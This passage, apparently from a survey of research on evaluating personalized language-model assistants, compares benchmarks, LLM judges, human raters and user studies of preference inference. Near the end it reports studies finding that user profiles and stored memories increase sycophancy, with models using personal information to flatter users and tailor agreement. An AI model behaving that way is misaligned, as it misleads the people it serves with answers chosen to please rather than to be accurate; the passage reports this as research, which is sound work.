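The prompt probably made overgeneralisation more likely, because Llama was told to list as many attributes as possible and encouraged to infer them from hints. Attributes with a confidence score of 0.4 were kept, even though the prompt defined that score as weak evidence. But Llama received the same prompt for both kinds of conversation, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the 22-point difference.

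*RealCompanion* found a similar tendency in chats of up to 120 days between ten people and an AI companion. Three systems wrote a description of each person from the full record, and all three added things the person had not revealed.

### Why invented conversations are easier

CUPID's simulated user gives far more evidence of a preference than a real person who asks for one translation and leaves.

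*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures how much simulated users differ from real ones in general. The researchers took users' goals from real WildChat conversations about coding and writing, and had language models play users with the same goals. Another model described how each user behaved, for example in making requests or giving feedback. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. On their scale, 0 means the two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. GPT-5.4 differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.48 on writing, and the best of 24 simulators on each task differed by 0.25 and 0.41.

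Such differences can make an assistant look better than it is. In the customer-service tests of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes.

But real users are not automatically more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the extracted attributes differed between users. An ordinary sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, below PrefEval (0.689) and PersonaLens (0.706), partly because many people only ask about code. The score rose to 0.737 only after the researchers filtered the users and picked a diverse group.

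### Which attributes matter to a request

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues took 41 requests from LIMA, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, rather than from the users themselves. They paired each request with the attributes of four WildChat users. The three raters and five language models then decided whether each attribute should affect the response.

Each human rater answered yes for about 20% of the attributes, while the models did so for 40% to 60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.426 between people, 0.597 between models and 0.300 between a person and a model. Several LLM judges can therefore agree with one another while applying a standard that people don't share.

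Much of the low agreement between people and models comes from how often each says yes. Suppose a person marks 20% of attributes as relevant, and a model marks 50%, including every one the person chose. They disagree on 30%, so

observed agreement = 0.70

chance agreement = (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.50

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A model that selects half of the attributes can score at most 0.40 for this person, even if it selects every relevant one. On the test items, the real models found between 82% and 98% of the attributes that the raters chose. But the raters had rejected more than 60% of the attributes that the models selected.

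In one request, the user asks how a mode differs from a scale in music theory, and one attribute describes the user as creative. Qwen3-4B labelled the attribute relevant because the answer could mention composing. That is a defensible reading of the instructions, which told both people and models to say yes if the attribute would change the response in any way. The human raters seem to have said yes only if the change would be worth making.

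Real use supports the stricter standard, since only 3.4% of a random sample of messages from *RealCompanion* depended on anything outside the current thread. Models also brought up earlier messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the prompt called them "memories", even if they weren't needed for the reply.

The raters' agreement with one another is not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with seven people, dropped two whose answers differed from the others', and then chose three whose pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. According to a caption in the paper, the rating screen showed the models' votes. If the raters paid attention to those votes, the true gap between people and models is probably larger than the measured one.

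### Personalized answers that people don't prefer

In the third stage, the models wrote two responses to each request, one generic and one using attributes that most raters had judged relevant. Poor extraction or selection therefore can't explain a bad result at this stage. The raters compared 80 pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalized response. They gave a separate rating for each attribute.

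The personalized response tied with or lost to the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization. Responses written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just above 3, while those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it, though the ranking of individual models is tentative with so few pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also found no clear advantage for personalization when people judged answers based on their own ChatGPT histories.

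The same five models then acted as judges. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with the raters' average, which measures how similarly the judge and the raters rank the responses.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
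| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every judge was more generous than the raters. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, Llama, an open model, matched people slightly better than the commercial models did, although they write that the commercial models matched people best. Llama was also by far the most generous, so a judge can rank responses relatively well and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

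A correlation of 0.376 sounds poor, but the raters' correlation with one another was only 0.325. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, a fourth person of the same kind would have a correlation with the average of the other three of about

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) = 0.44

The best judges were thus only a little worse at ranking than another outsider would probably have been.

### Why some judges reward "given your interest in"

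An opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning" is easy to spot as a sign of personalization, even when the rest of the response is generic, while better-chosen examples are much harder to notice. Spohn and colleagues had already shown that surface cues like this opening raise a judge's score even when the writer knows nothing about the user.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the responses that explicitly mentioned an attribute. Several open models rated these responses higher than the rest. People rated the two groups almost the same, with a difference of 0.03 points, as did GPT-5.4 (−0.07). Claude rated responses with explicit mentions 0.39 points lower.

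Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses generally also rewarded mentions more when judging. The correlation across the five models was 0.90, meaning that the two rankings were identical except for one swap between neighbours. Claude mentioned an attribute in only 5% of its responses, the lowest rate of the five. The same training plausibly shapes both how a model writes and how it judges writing, though five models are too few to establish this. If this explanation is right, a benchmark will favour models that write like its judge.

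LLM judges do better on some questions. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 90% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.80. The raters, nine computer science students, saw a user's profile and chose the response that was more personalized and useful. Recognising which response uses more of a profile is probably easier than deciding whether that response would be better for the user. The responses also came from small models before and after fine-tuning, so some of the differences may have been obvious.

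### What training on the ratings repaired

Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to train small models for each stage. The table compares these models' results with the best result from a model without this training.

| Task and measure | Best without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting doubtful attributes, F1 | 0.634 | 0.726 |
| Choosing relevant attributes, F1 | 0.515 | 0.641 |
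| Rating responses, correlation with people | 0.376 | about 0.3 |

For the first task, they trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model. It caught 93% of the doubtful attributes, but the raters had accepted about four in ten of those it flagged. It still did better than larger models. The published scores imply that about 35% of the test attributes were doubtful, so accepting every attribute would have been right about 65% of the time. Given the same instructions as the raters, the five larger models scored between 64% and 68%. With a prompt based on the common errors, the models caught more doubtful attributes, but most also rejected many more good ones.

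Zhang and colleagues then sent flagged attributes back to the extraction model for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. Some of the improvement may come from making attributes safer but less useful. For example, few raters would object to "once asked for a French translation", but it would rarely help an assistant.

For relevance, they used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, rewarding answers that matched the raters' majority vote. The model's F1 rose from 0.417 to 0.641. Its precision rose from 0.267 to 0.611, but its recall fell from 0.942 to 0.674, so it missed about a third of the attributes that people considered relevant. In the music example, the trained model classified creativity as irrelevant to a basic definition. The test covered only five requests, and the same three people labelled the training and test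 data. The model may have learned these raters' threshold rather than a more general sense of relevance.

Training did not produce a reliable judge of finished responses. Three small reward models reached a correlation of about 0.3 with people's ratings, no better than the stronger untrained judges. The reward models had few ratings to learn from, and the raters often disagreed, so a larger dataset might give a different result.

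### How AlpsBench turns dialogues into tests

AlpsBench uses 2,500 WildChat dialogues of 6 to 249 turns. It stores what each dialogue reveals about the user as a list of memories and tests four tasks:

| Task | What the model gets | What it has to produce | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A dialogue | Memories, marked as explicit or implicit | F1 |
| Update | Old memories and a new dialogue | Memories, marked as kept, added or changed | F1 |
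| Retrieval | A request, one relevant memory and 100 to 1,000 others | The relevant memory | Recall |
| Use | A dialogue and a request | A response | LLM judge |

In the last task, the judge checks whether the response recalls stated facts about the user (persona awareness), fits the user's implicit preferences (preference following), separates real facts from role play, and follows earlier instructions. The judge also rates the response's emotional intelligence from 1 to 5.

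DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the memories, and Xiao and colleagues kept only users with at least one implicit memory. GPT-5.2 then wrote the test requests, the reference answers and the new dialogues for the update task. Two annotators independently checked every item, and another round of review settled their disagreements.

The annotators agreed well. On extraction, the overlap between their sets of memories was 0.763 (measured by F1), and across the first two tasks their kappas for a memory's type, category and time scope ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Agreement among Zhang and colleagues' raters on extracted attributes was only 0.314, but they were judging whether a claim about a person was justified, which is harder than classifying it. Annotators who check a draft can catch a wrong memory more easily than they can notice a missing one, so the answer key probably still reflects which memories DeepSeek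 extracted.

This could favour the models that helped to build the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is also the judge, had the best extraction score (0.674), and GPT-5.2 had the best update score (0.779). They led the next model by only 0.002 and 0.011, so a small advantage could have put them first. The judge's agreement with human experts ranged from 73% on extraction to 96% on retrieval.

Extracting implicit memories is the part of AlpsBench closest to preference inference. GPT-4.1-mini extracted 55% of the explicit memories but only 0.3% of the implicit ones. DeepSeek extracted 54% of the explicit memories and 47% of the implicit ones, although an implicit memory could enter the draft only if DeepSeek had already detected it.

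In the retrieval task, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash found the relevant memory among 1,000 distractors about 94% of the time, while a search by shared words found it 21% of the time. But GPT-5.2 wrote each request around a memory, so every request has a relevant memory to find. The task therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognize when not to use past interactions, which was the main weakness that Zhang and colleagues found.

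### Better recall, worse answers

Xiao and colleagues also tested seven memory systems, all using GPT-4.1-mini to write the response. These are the results for the model alone and five of the systems:

| System | Extraction recall | Persona awareness | Preference following | Fact or role play | Emotional intelligence (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 0.358 | 0.411 | 0.501 | 0.260 | 2.79 |
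| EverMemOS | 0.934 | 0.725 | 0.789 | 0.167 | 2.68 |
| A-Mem | 0.883 | 0.290 | 0.542 | 0.224 | 1.98 |
| MemOS | 0.824 | 0.260 | 0.494 | 0.144 | 2.05 |
| LightMem | 0.812 | 0.253 | 0.441 | 0.158 | 1.79 |
| Mem0 | 0.692 | 0.256 | 0.412 | 0.164 | 1.88 |

All five systems captured far more about the user than GPT-4.1-mini did alone, but only EverMemOS improved persona awareness. All seven did worse than the model alone at separating fact from role play and at emotional intelligence.

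Storing fewer false memories didn't solve the problem either. Only 5% of EverMemOS's memories matched the answer key, yet it followed preferences best. Mem0 had the best balance of precision and recall, but it did worse than GPT-4.1-mini alone on every measure in the last four columns.

The role-play test checks for the same mistake as the fictional cover letter in Zhang and colleagues' data. If a middle-aged professional once played a student in a story, a system that stored "is a student" might include that when later helping with their CV. But a model can also pass by ignoring the history. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.734 on this test but only 0.182 on preference following. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.836 is more convincing because the model also scored 0.583 on preference following.

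Xiao and colleagues attribute the losses to models relying too heavily on retrieved memories. The quality of those memories also matters, since GPT-4.1-mini's emotional intelligence score rose from 2.79 to 3.21 when it received the correct memories from the answer key. Xiao and colleagues don't report a no-history baseline for the responses.

### How much outsiders can know

Neither study asked the WildChat users whether the labels were right. How far outsiders can be trusted depends on the question.

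People agree fairly well when the history determines the correct response. For *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) invented 403 scenarios and decided in advance how the history should affect each response. (Xinyi Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of *Less Is Personal*.) For each scenario, they generated one correct response and one with a deliberate error. Two people judged responses to 100 scenarios and agreed with a kappa of 0.72. They caught 94.4% of the responses that neglected a relevant preference, while the best LLM judge with published results, Kimi K2.5, caught 63.9%.

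But people caught only 56.3% of the responses that used information where it didn't apply, compared with 70.0% for Kimi. Kimi caught more partly because it rejected more responses in general, including 26% of the correct ones, compared with 5.5% for people. Still, human raters can't be assumed to notice every unwanted use of someone's history.

Outside raters agree much less about how a conversation felt to the person in it. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 people read film recommendation dialogues and rated them from the point of view of the person seeking a film. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five ratings raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. The raters also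 tended to score supposedly separate qualities according to their general impression.

More raters make the average steadier, but not necessarily closer to what the person thinks. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels that 123 social media users gave their own posts with labels from other people and from language models. Kappa between the writer and the majority of outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Average F1 was 0.28 for outsiders who differed from the writer in at least two of age group, gender and race, 0.32 for those who matched on all three, and 0.40 for language models. Emotions are not preferences, but the result shows that models can be closer to the truth than human raters, so a disagreement between the two doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

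In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), three people read a profile of a survey respondent and guessed which of two answers the respondent had given to an opinion question. Their majority vote was right in 63.3% of 300 cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for random guessing. The profiles contained mostly demographic facts, so people who had read a long conversation might do better.

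## Asking the users themselves

Outside raters and LLM judges have to guess what a user would think of a response. Asking the user avoids this, but researchers seldom do it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 relied on tests without live users, 18 of them with synthetic user data, and only two also included a study with the system's intended users.

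Balepur and colleagues built a personalized research assistant and ran the usual tests on it. They then looked for what those tests had missed by watching real researchers use it.

### A research assistant that shows its inferences

The assistant, MyScholarQA, answers a scientific question with a report drawn from published papers. It works in three steps:

1. The user picks some papers, and a language model writes a profile of the user from them. The profile consists of single sentences about what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they want to reach and what they believe. Each sentence cites passages from the papers, and the user can edit it or switch it off.
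2. The user asks a question, and the system proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. Some actions depend on the profile and others only on the question. The user decides which to keep.
3. The system writes the report and highlights the passages that carry out each action.

People in the study could bring their own papers, or ones they admired, wished they had written or needed for a current project. Because they chose the papers for the study, this history probably gives clearer evidence of their interests than an ordinary record would.

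For the usual kind of test, Balepur and colleagues paired questions from an existing benchmark with the papers of computer scientists who had not asked those questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, rated 97% of the profile sentences as consistent with the papers they cited. When given a user's profile, it chose the personalized actions over the generic ones more than 91% of the time. Their system's reports beat those of five other systems on three of five measures.

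An early trial with five computer science students gave a less clear result. All five preferred the personalized report to a generic one, but they liked the generic and personalized actions at about the same rate, roughly 60%. The students were deciding which actions they wanted, rather than which ones fitted a profile, as the judge had done.

### What 21 researchers disliked

For the main study, Balepur and colleagues hired 21 computer science researchers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All already used research assistants of this kind. Each brought five papers and three questions, and spent 90 minutes using the system, thinking aloud and rating what it produced. They spent about half that time on the profile.

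The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile sentences, actions and passages they rated. Several were surprised by how much the system had inferred from a few papers. But they rated only this system, so the 73% doesn't show how much the personalization added.

One researcher read all 1,044 judgments and sorted the complaints, and another checked 60 of them and agreed on 90%. These were the nine most common faults. The percentages appear to be shares of the complaints about each kind of output.

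| Output | Fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies to the user in general what is true of only some papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that the report would leave too much out | 43.8% |
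| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of what the action required | 22.8% |

A profile sentence can pass the usual test of being consistent with the cited papers and still be useless. For example, "You enumerate contributions" passes, but it is also true of most computer scientists.

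Balepur and colleagues write that their earlier measures had missed all these faults, which seems slightly too strong. One had already shown that personalized actions contradicted the question more often than generic ones did, which is close to straying from it. Another checked whether reports followed the actions, and a third rated how specific each profile sentence was to one researcher. These measures gave some warning of the faults but didn't show how much users would be bothered by them.

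Other complaints would be very hard to detect without asking users. Some profile sentences were accurate but unimportant to the user. Some participants rejected an action because they didn't trust the system to carry it out, so a user who rejects an action may still want the result.

### Whether a judge could have predicted the complaints

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could find the faults when told what to look for. For each fault, they took the outputs that users had disliked for that reason and matched each with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other as similar as possible in style to the disliked one. The similar output makes it harder for a judge to succeed by reacting to style alone.

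The four judges had to predict whether the user had liked each output. They saw what the user had seen, including the papers and the actions, as well as a definition of the fault and six worked examples. The user had liked two-thirds of the outputs, so always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that on any fault.

This is strong evidence that the judges couldn't stand in for the users, but weaker evidence that the judges had learned nothing about them. The percentages in the table suggest that each fault had only about 18 to 43 complaints. With 20 complaints, the test would contain 60 outputs, and a judge that always answered "liked" would get 40 right. A judge would need to get at least 47 right to be significantly better by the usual standard, and more after Balepur and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons.

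Accuracy also leaves out some useful information. Suppose a judge flags 14 of the 20 outputs a user disliked and 16 of the 40 the user liked. It is right 38 times, while always answering "liked" would be right 40 times. Yet the user disliked 47% of the outputs it flags, compared with 33% of all outputs, so its flags would still help a developer decide what to check.

Balepur and colleagues found that changing the number of worked examples made little difference, and suggest that training a judge on more data might help. They compared the judges with a fixed answer, not with other people, so the experiment can't show whether a fellow researcher would have predicted the complaints better.

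### Judging for somebody else

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may find such predictions difficult too. It studied "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own tasks and judging it by feel. Of the 51 mostly technical people surveyed, 82% had done this.

They then automated the process for invented users. A language model rewrote coding problems to suit a described user, and LLM judges compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. When the described user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the rewritten ones. The figure was 8% on neutral paraphrases, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change.

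Six graduate students checked a small sample of these comparisons. On the original problems, pairs of students chose the same overall winner 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. On the personalized problems, they agreed only 40% of the time, with a kappa of −0.17, slightly worse than chance. Agreement between students and LLM judges fell from 90% to 50%. The LLM judges agreed with one another on every personalized problem, but Itzhak and colleagues had selected the sample partly for that agreement.

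The sample is too small to show that personalization caused the drop. It had 32 comparisons, of which eight were personalized according to the text, though the published agreement figures imply ten. All six students seem to have judged the same personalized comparison, which would account for 15 of the 24 pairs of judgments on personalized comparisons. If the students split three against three on it, only 6 of those 15 pairs would agree, which is also 40%, so one difficult comparison could explain most of the drop.

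Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The personalized problems had longer answers, and some students admitted to skimming. They also found it hard to judge whether an answer met technical preferences they didn't share. Since the users were invented, nobody could say which students were right.

### Predicting a person's choices one at a time

A log of a user's choices can cover many conversations, while an interview covers only one sitting. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots, people saw several responses to their own messages and indicated which they liked best. Unlike purchases, these choices don't depend on price or availability.

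Shen and colleagues turned these records into a sequential test. They sampled 50 people with more than 20 turns each, for a total of 1,206 turns. At each turn, a system receives only the person's earlier choices and predicts which of the new responses they picked. It then receives the actual choice and updates its estimate of the person's preferences before the next turn.

Their own system, HyperTrace, keeps five competing guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language. A language model estimates how much the user would like each response if a given guess were true, and a formula turns these estimates into probabilities of choosing each one. After the real choice,

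new weight of a guess ∝ old weight × probability it gave to the real choice

Suppose there are two guesses, "wants short answers" and "wants detail", each with a weight of 0.5. The user picks a short answer, which had a probability of 0.8 under the first guess and 0.3 under the second. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.40 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The second guess keeps some weight because the user may have wanted a short answer only that time.

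The test has two other measures. One takes a response that the system wrote for the user and computes

response alignment = similarity to the chosen response − similarity to the closest rejected response

A language model scores similarity from 0 to 5. If the new response scores 4 for similarity to the chosen response, and 3 and 1 for similarity to two rejected ones, its alignment is 1. The other measure compares the system's final profile with what the person wrote in a survey about how they like chatbots to communicate, also on a scale from 0 to 5.

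These are the PRISM results, with the first two measures averaged over turns after the twentieth. HyperAlign and Hydra are earlier personalization methods.

| Method | Choices predicted | Response alignment | Profile match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five choices | 51.6% | −0.22 | – |
| Five most similar past choices | 46.9% | −0.34 | – |
| Running list of preferences | 54.4% | −0.14 | 3.91 |
| HyperAlign | 49.6% | −0.01 | 3.94 |
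| Hydra | 50.8% | – | – |
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 0.07 | 4.19 |

HyperTrace's accuracy was 22 points higher than on the first turn, when it had no information about the user. The first turn is an imperfect no-history baseline, because PRISM conversations usually open with up to four responses and continue with two at a time, which makes guessing easier after the opening message.

HyperTrace's lead over the other methods is better evidence, because they all faced the same choices, but it is still uncertain. HyperTrace beat the running list by 7 points, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The error is this large because the fifty people took 1,206 turns in total, and only about 200 of those came after a person's twentieth turn.

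Even the best system mispredicted nearly four in ten choices. Some of those choices may have been close to arbitrary, since the later pairs of responses in PRISM come from the same model and can be very similar. HyperTrace's alignment score of 0.07 means its own responses were barely closer to the ones people chose than to the ones they rejected.

### How much there is to gain

If people mostly like the same responses, even perfect knowledge of a user would add little. Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated users' preferences to compare ways of choosing a response. The baseline always used the model with the highest average appeal. A router, which picks among responses that several models have already written, had a predicted win rate against this baseline of 54% using only the prompt and 65% using the user's preferences as well. Knowing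 the user's preferences therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain over an even split.

These win rates are predicted from the estimated preferences, not from new judgments by users. The router is also given those preferences, while an assistant would have to infer them from a user's history. If the same estimates determine both the router's choices and their scores, errors in the estimates don't lower its win rate. An assistant that relied on routing alone would probably gain less than the 65% suggests, and even at 65%, the baseline's response would win about a third of the time.

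Zervas found that stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as using a personalized router, and that doing both worked better. The router also chose models with lower average benchmark scores, so the best model on average is often not the best for a particular person.

Rankings by individual users seem to support this. *Personalized Benchmarking* ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous responses. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 by one statistical method and 0.43 by another. Such a large difference suggests that the lower figure partly reflects noise, because each person cast few votes per model.

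*TasteRoute* (2026), a system that chooses among video generators, includes a stricter test of individual taste, using pairs of videos on which two annotators had opposite preferences. A router that ignores who is asking is right for one annotator and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50%. The personalized router scored 55.2%, a small gain that can't come from picking videos everybody likes.

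Many of the differences between users' preferences may be fairly simple. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary study of votes from the Chatbot Arena site (now called LMArena), Caoui (2025) found that tastes varied mainly in style, including length, tone and formatting. The analysis infers tastes from people's prompts, so differences between tasks may look like differences between people. If tastes do vary mainly in style, a system could win many comparisons by learning that someone likes short answers without bullet points, even if it never inferred a more specific preference, such as a dislike of noisy restaurants.

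### The costs of asking

The main expense in the MyScholarQA study was the researchers' time, because they attended all 21 of the 90-minute interviews and then sorted the complaints by hand. Paying participants $30 to $40 an hour came to about $1,100. The 1,044 judgments come from only 21 people, all in computer science, so they are weak evidence of how often a historian or a nurse would have the same complaints. They also apply only to the outputs those people saw. Developers can rerun a stored benchmark on a new model overnight, but to learn what the users think of its answers, they would have to bring them back.

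The same person may also give a different verdict on another day. Someone with a deadline may want a short report that would have seemed thin a week earlier. Asking people to rate some outputs again after a few weeks would show how stable their verdicts are. If they repeated their first verdict 80% of the time, a judge that matched 80% of those first verdicts would do about as well as the users themselves.

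Users' judgments of a system also change as they gain experience with it. One participant avoided complex actions until they were convinced that MyScholarQA could handle the basics. Others expected it to save them a lot of time, which they couldn't know after one session. Balepur and colleagues recommend longer studies that also record behaviour, such as how long a task takes and which citations people open.

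Users may also praise a system because it seems to know them. One student in the early trial compared some of the system's suggestions to talking with a colleague who knew their work. Such praise may be deserved, but a model can also use what it knows about someone to flatter them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, point out that personal information helps a model tailor its agreement to the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that, across 13 models, profiles and stored memories consistently increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A satisfied user might therefore have received a worse answer.

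The participants in the MyScholarQA study objected when the system overstated their expertise, but some trusted its report too much. When the report had no highlight for an action, they assumed that no relevant research existed, although the system may have failed to find or mark it.

Comparing each researcher's profile with someone else's would help show whether researchers rate a profile highly because it is accurate or because they enjoy being recognised. Each researcher would rate two profiles without knowing their origin, one based on their own papers and one on the papers of someone in the same field. If they liked both almost equally, their praise would be weak evidence that the system had understood them well.

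## How the benchmarks compare: sources of truth and rival explanations for a good score

Several controls help explain a good score, such as replacing a user's history with somebody else's. No benchmark in this table includes all of them. The last column lists the main controls that each benchmark's designers ran.

| Benchmark | History the model sees | Source of the ground truth | Scoring | Main controls |
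|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | The user's past texts or labels | A text or label from the same user, withheld | Accuracy, rating error, ROUGE | No history; random item from any user |
| PersonalBench | A blogger's posts | The blogger's other posts | LUAR, function words, LLM judge | No history; wrong blogger; neutral summaries |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Invented conversations | Preferences GPT-5 gave the persona | Multiple choice, LLM judges | Filter for questions answerable without history; stereotype split |
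| CUPID | Eight conversations with a simulated user | The persona's preference in one context | LLM matching and ratings | Relevant conversations only; true preference given; second generator |
| RealPref | Invented conversations | The invented user's profile | LLM ratings, fixed-choice questions | No conversation; same preference stated or hinted |
| APM | A simulated user's prompts, normally two | A random rule | LLM judge on narrow properties | No personalization; redrawn rules; true preference given |
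| VIBE-Bench | Two to four invented conversations | Links taken from psychology | Accuracy, ROUGE-L | No history; shuffled histories; trait given |
| APeB | 60 days of shopping and viewing records | The product the user bought | Rank of that product | No history; another user's history |
| iPrefBench | One persona's phone data | A profile that people checked | LLM judge with a rubric | No history, for one model |
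| Re-Centering Humans | Real chatbot conversations | Three outside raters | Agreement with the raters | Generic response; synthetic conversations |
| AlpsBench | Real chatbot conversations | Model drafts that annotators corrected | F1, recall, LLM judge | Correct memories given |
| Personalized RewardBench | A forum user's earlier posts | Needs extracted from the user's new post | Choice between two responses | No history; true needs given; style checks |
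| MyScholarQA study | Papers the user picked | The user's own verdict | Ratings and interviews | None in the main study |

### Invented users and real users

The main trade-off is between invented users, whose preferences are known for certain, and real users, whose preferences have to be inferred from their choices. If GPT-5 generates a profile of a retired dairy farmer who avoids milk, that preference is true by definition. A real shopper who buys a rosemary hair oil may like it, but may also have bought it as a gift or because it was the only one in stock.

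The preferences of invented users are certain, but which reply suits a person with those preferences is still a judgment, and most of these benchmarks use another language model to make it. Records of real people can also be certain, such as the headline a journalist's article carried. The uncertainty is in inferring what a person would want an assistant to do from what that person did.

*HorizonBench* invents its users but bases the way their preferences change on a survey of 160 people. The participants rated their own preferences seven times over 13 weeks, before and after planned life events, for a total of 83,024 ratings. The researchers used these ratings to set how likely a preference is to change after an event, and by how much. The invented users' preferences should therefore change about as often as real people's do, although the individual preferences are still not those of any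 real person.

With invented users, designers can also include misleading answers that would be hard to arrange with real records. *HorizonBench* lists among the possible answers the user's old preference, which a model will pick if it finds a relevant remark but misses the later change.

Invented users are better for finding out why a model fails, because designers can change one thing at a time, but real users are needed to find out whether fixing the failure helps anyone. Results from the two can differ. For example, *Reward Basis Decomposition* recovered planted preferences but could not reliably improve predictions of real users' preferences.

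### Five ways to score well without inferring a preference

A user's history may raise a model's score more by giving an example of the task than by revealing the user's preferences. For instance, an old subject line shows roughly how long subject lines are, whoever wrote it. LaMP and LongLaMP test for this by putting a random item from any user in the prompt. A model trained on the benchmark can learn the format from its training data, so the equivalent control is to retrain it with the histories shuffled among users, as Jiang and colleagues did for jobs and hobbies in VIBE-Bench. The other user's history should be as long as the original, as it is in APeB's paired test, or prompt length could explain the difference in scores.

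Reliance on population priors is harder to detect because the priors are often right. PersonaMem-v2 separates out the preferences that go against a stereotype, and APM randomizes the link between traits and preferences. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) looks for the guesses directly. Its benchmark, MirageBench, gives each of 150 personas 15 attributes, such as job, hobbies and diet, but reveals only three to the model, so any claim about the other twelve goes beyond the evidence. The design separates guesses that reproduce population statistics from guesses with no support. An ordinary accuracy score would reward the first kind whenever the persona was typical.

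A model's average score can rise while its responses become less specific to each person. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), adding a demographic profile raised average alignment accuracy by up to 0.27 for five of seven models. The whole gain came from making responses for people in the same group more alike. The paper therefore recommends measuring how well a model preserves differences between individuals, instead of relying on accuracy for groups.

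A model can also score well by writing what judges like. Spohn and colleagues showed this using responses written as if the model knew the user, and Zhang and colleagues by comparing LLM judges with people. *UXBench Pro* (2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes what the evaluator knows. The evaluator preferred the response written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it hadn't seen the profile, and in 54.8% when it had. That difference of almost eight points came entirely from the evaluator's information. Showing the evaluator a different user's profile would also be useful, because an evaluator that gives the same verdict with the wrong profile isn't judging how well the response fits the user.

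Style copying can raise any score that compares the output with the user's own words. Wu and colleagues exposed it in LaMP by removing the inputs from the history and leaving only the user's old outputs. PersonalBench measures stylistic resemblance directly, and its neutral summaries keep the blogger's voice out of the no-history baseline. APM's random rule separates how people write from what they want to read. PRISM's records of choices might let researchers do the same with real people, by selecting users who write briefly but consistently choose long responses.

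Finally, the model that writes the test items may leave traces in them. Because its prompt includes the user's preference when it writes the right reply, that reply may be a little longer or more concrete than the wrong ones. PersonaMem-v2's filter catches only the traces that GPT-5 can exploit. Kim and colleagues generated extra data with two other models to see whether the same model still came first in CUPID. Neither check tests how right replies differ from wrong ones.

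### A direct check for generator traces

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, does examine that difference. It has 2,830 pairs of responses to forum questions, each from a different user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, the right one using a list of what the user needed and the wrong one following instructions to avoid meeting those needs. A reward model must pick the right response, normally without the user's history.

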